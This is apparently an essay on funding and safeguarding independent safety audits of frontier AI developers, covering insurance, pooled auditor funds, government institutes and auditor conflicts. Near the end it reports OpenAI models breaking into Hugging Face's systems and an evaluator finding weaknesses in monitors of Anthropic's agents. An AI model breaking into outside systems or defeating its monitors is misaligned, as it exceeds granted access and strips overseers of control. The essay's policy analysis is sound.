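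Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. Leaving aside costs and profit, an insurer covering that harm should charge $10 million a year. If it estimates the chance at 0.2%, it will charge $2 million and lose $8 million a year on average. This gives it a strong reason to be accurate, though the loss could take a long time to appear. In any one year there is a 99% chance of no claim, so the underwriter who made the mistake may have collected several bonuses and left before anyone notices.

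In the largest disasters, the insurer would pay for only a small part of the harm. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and the policy pays at most $10 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment is $10 million. Its financial incentive to study the danger is therefore a hundredth of what it would be if it had to pay for all the harm.

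Weil accepts that private insurance cannot cover the worst cases, and suggests several additions. Every frontier developer could owe a share of the damage when any one of them causes a disaster, as the owners of American nuclear reactors do. A similar proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) predicted that developers would then watch one another more closely and might set up a joint insurer. The government could also pay part of the cost, as it would after a terrorist attack. The American terrorism scheme caps total payouts at $100 billion a year, but Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

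Money for the victims could come from sources other than ordinary insurance. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure developers and charge each one according to its risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests making developers sell catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments, but could lose the money if a defined disaster occurred. Either plan could raise far more than an ordinary policy. Trout concedes, however, that a government would be no more able to pay for an existential catastrophe than a company would.

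Weil's most persuasive reply is that many precautions reduce both ordinary and extreme risks. An insurer that requires better protection against model theft, or closer monitoring of what the model does, also makes a catastrophe less likely. But this won't always be true. A filter against requests for help with biological weapons might prevent almost no ordinary claims, so an insurer would have little reason to demand a good one.

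Insurance is hard to price even for smaller harms. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify customers' security. Weil answers that insurers covered early satellites and nuclear reactors without a record of past losses. They can charge more when the risk is unclear, which gives a developer a reason to disclose more.

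Insurance solves the problem only if the insurer chooses the auditor. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports a hope that insurers could rely on mandatory audits. But if the developer had picked a lenient auditor, a premium based on that audit would be too low.

Some advocates of insurance have a stake in it. Trout, Dattani and Kvist point out in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that America's first fire insurance mutual, which Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752, encouraged people to build in brick. Trout and Dattani work at the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain customers if insurance became compulsory, though Trout's 2024 plan would have excluded private insurers.

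### A common pool that assigns auditors

A fund that chooses and pays auditors would remove the developer's choice most directly. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argued for letting a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or paying them from a central fund. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) describe a fund to which each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Brundage and colleagues include regulator-run pools and industry levies among the options that deserve research.

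Capital spending may be the wrong basis for the levy. A developer that rents its computing power could spend billions on training models while owning few data centres, so it would pay too little. Total spending on computing would be a fairer basis.

Suppose the fund assigns auditors to six developers by random draw from four qualified auditing organizations. Before each draw, it removes any auditor with a serious tie to the developer, such as a lead auditor who recently worked there. If each auditor has to avoid two developers, a developer has between two and three possible auditors on average. The fund draws one of them at random and gives no auditor more than two developers. Two years later it draws again, leaving out the current auditor. Some developers may then have only one possible auditor left, so they will know in advance which one they will get.

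A favourable report would not earn the auditor more work or a higher fee, so being able to guess matters less than it might seem. The fund would also need cooling-off periods, because a developer could still offer jobs to the auditor's staff.

The fund would then have to arrange the repeat tests that kept auditors honest in the Gujarat experiment. With only four auditors, it would be risky to have them check one another. Each could go easy on the others and expect the same in return, or criticise a rival unfairly to damage its reputation. University researchers or a government institute could repeat the tests instead, since they would not compete with the auditors for work.

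A random draw might also send specialists in biological weapons to audit computer security. The fund could avoid this by drawing only the lead auditor at random. The lead auditor would then hire specialists for each part of the work, subject to the fund's approval and the same rules on conflicts of interest.

Money should not be the main difficulty. Six audits at the second assurance level would cost at least $6 million a year, by Brundage and colleagues' rough figures. Repeating a fifth of the work might add $1.2 million. If each of the six developers paid only $10 million, the fund would have $60 million, enough for much deeper audits.

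The industry as a whole could still have too much influence over the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to bring together the founding members and provide the first money. Under a voluntary scheme, an auditor would no longer have to fear losing one developer's business, but all six might stop contributing if the fund's auditors kept finding serious problems. A voluntary scheme can start sooner because no legislature has to act first. But to survive a series of unfavorable reports, the fund would need a law that makes payment compulsory and stops developers from refusing their assigned auditor.

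### Testing by government institutes

A government institute does not need a developer's fee, and it can keep testing a company that dislikes its findings if the law gives it access. Brundage and colleagues reported that the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had substantially less. ARI (2026) proposes that the US government test the models and inspect the safety practices of every large developer from the start. Licensed private auditors might help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences.

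Officials may also know things that private auditors do not. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that evaluators must consult intelligence and security agencies, because classified information could affect whether a model is safe to release. For example, an agency might know that a hostile group lacks just one skill that the model could supply.

But a government may want its AI companies to succeed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It now wants better measurement to "build trust and support confident adoption". Good tests can help people adopt AI safely, and the new name is not evidence that any institute has softened a finding. Still, an institute whose government is promoting AI has a conflict of interest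 whenever a test result might put customers off. The US agency that regulated offshore drilling while collecting revenue from it had a similar conflict.

A government could reduce this conflict by giving the institute a fixed budget, separating it from the department that promotes the industry, and requiring it to publish its results on a set date. Ministers could still pressure the institute, but it would be harder to do so quietly.

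Leicht thinks the Center in the United States has talented staff but is caught up in the politics of the Department of Commerce. He would rather have the government require developers to admit independent evaluators, who could keep working if responsibility for AI moved to another department. He also thinks it would be too intrusive to place officials permanently inside private companies. In the short term, his plan relies on phone calls from the White House instead of a law. He admits that this gives the administration a great deal of discretion, and that people who distrust the administration will be less comfortable with the plan.

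Public and private auditors can share the work. Stein compared nine auditing regimes in other industries and found that the best division depends heavily on the industry and the kind of audit. For example, a government institute could handle tests that involve classified information, while private auditors could check whether a developer had followed its own release rules.

### Too few experts without a stake

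All these schemes would draw on the same small group of people. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, many of them in government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. If the field has 300 people and six developers each need a resident team of ten, those teams would take up a fifth of the field. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, who often have the technical skills and might welcome the extra income.

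Many of the best-qualified people own shares in a frontier developer, often because they used to work there. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares at short notice. Excluding all shareholders could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar the lead auditor from holding shares directly in the company under audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They would tolerate holdings through an index fund but want clearer rules for them.

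An expert who discloses owning shares in a developer could still lose money from an adverse finding. A sensible compromise would be to let experts with shares help design a test and have someone without shares judge the results.

Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that people who have recently left a developer could do a narrow technical job for the audit instead of leading it. The danger is that the official leader becomes a front for a former employee who does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues think making the leader personally sign the findings might help.

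An auditor's hope of a future job with a developer is harder to disclose than shares in it. A long cooling-off period before auditors could join a developer would reduce the temptation, but it could also put people off becoming auditors at all, because developers are the main alternative employers. Friendships matter too. Leicht worries that evaluators who spend months among a developer's staff will become reluctant to criticise them, and suggests rotating them, but there are so few evaluators that the same people would soon return to the same developer.

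Even groups campaigning for better audits face these problems. Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Its donors included Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former employees of frontier developers. Brundage said these employees "would love to see more accountability". They may well, but some may also own shares whose value depends on what auditors find. METR refuses donations from such employees.

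### Access, secrecy and tools

An independently chosen auditor can achieve little if the developer controls what it sees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts to place evaluators inside a developer. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The evaluators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

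Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, and require the developer to explain any refusal. Having evaluators work on site protects secrets better than sending the secrets out, because the developer can limit what leaves the building. The developer could remove sensitive details, but not embarrassing findings, from the published report, and the evaluators would tell readers if a removal affected their conclusions. These rules would need an outside arbiter. Kalkar and colleagues report that tension over publication already threatens the independence of embedded evaluators.

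There are so few auditors that developers will find it hard to avoid sharing them, and a shared auditor could also carry secrets between competitors. Using a separate team for each developer would help but would need more people. Brundage and colleagues mention software that lets evaluators run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, though only on small systems not in public use.

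Finally, auditors increasingly need AI. The Hugging Face incident was so large that investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. If an auditor uses the developer's own model to search for that developer's mistakes, the model may miss the same things its makers missed. The developer can also withdraw any free credits it gives the auditor. A common fund could instead buy computing power and access to several companies' models at ordinary prices. An auditor could then have two rival models search the same records and ask people to read the cases where the models disagree.
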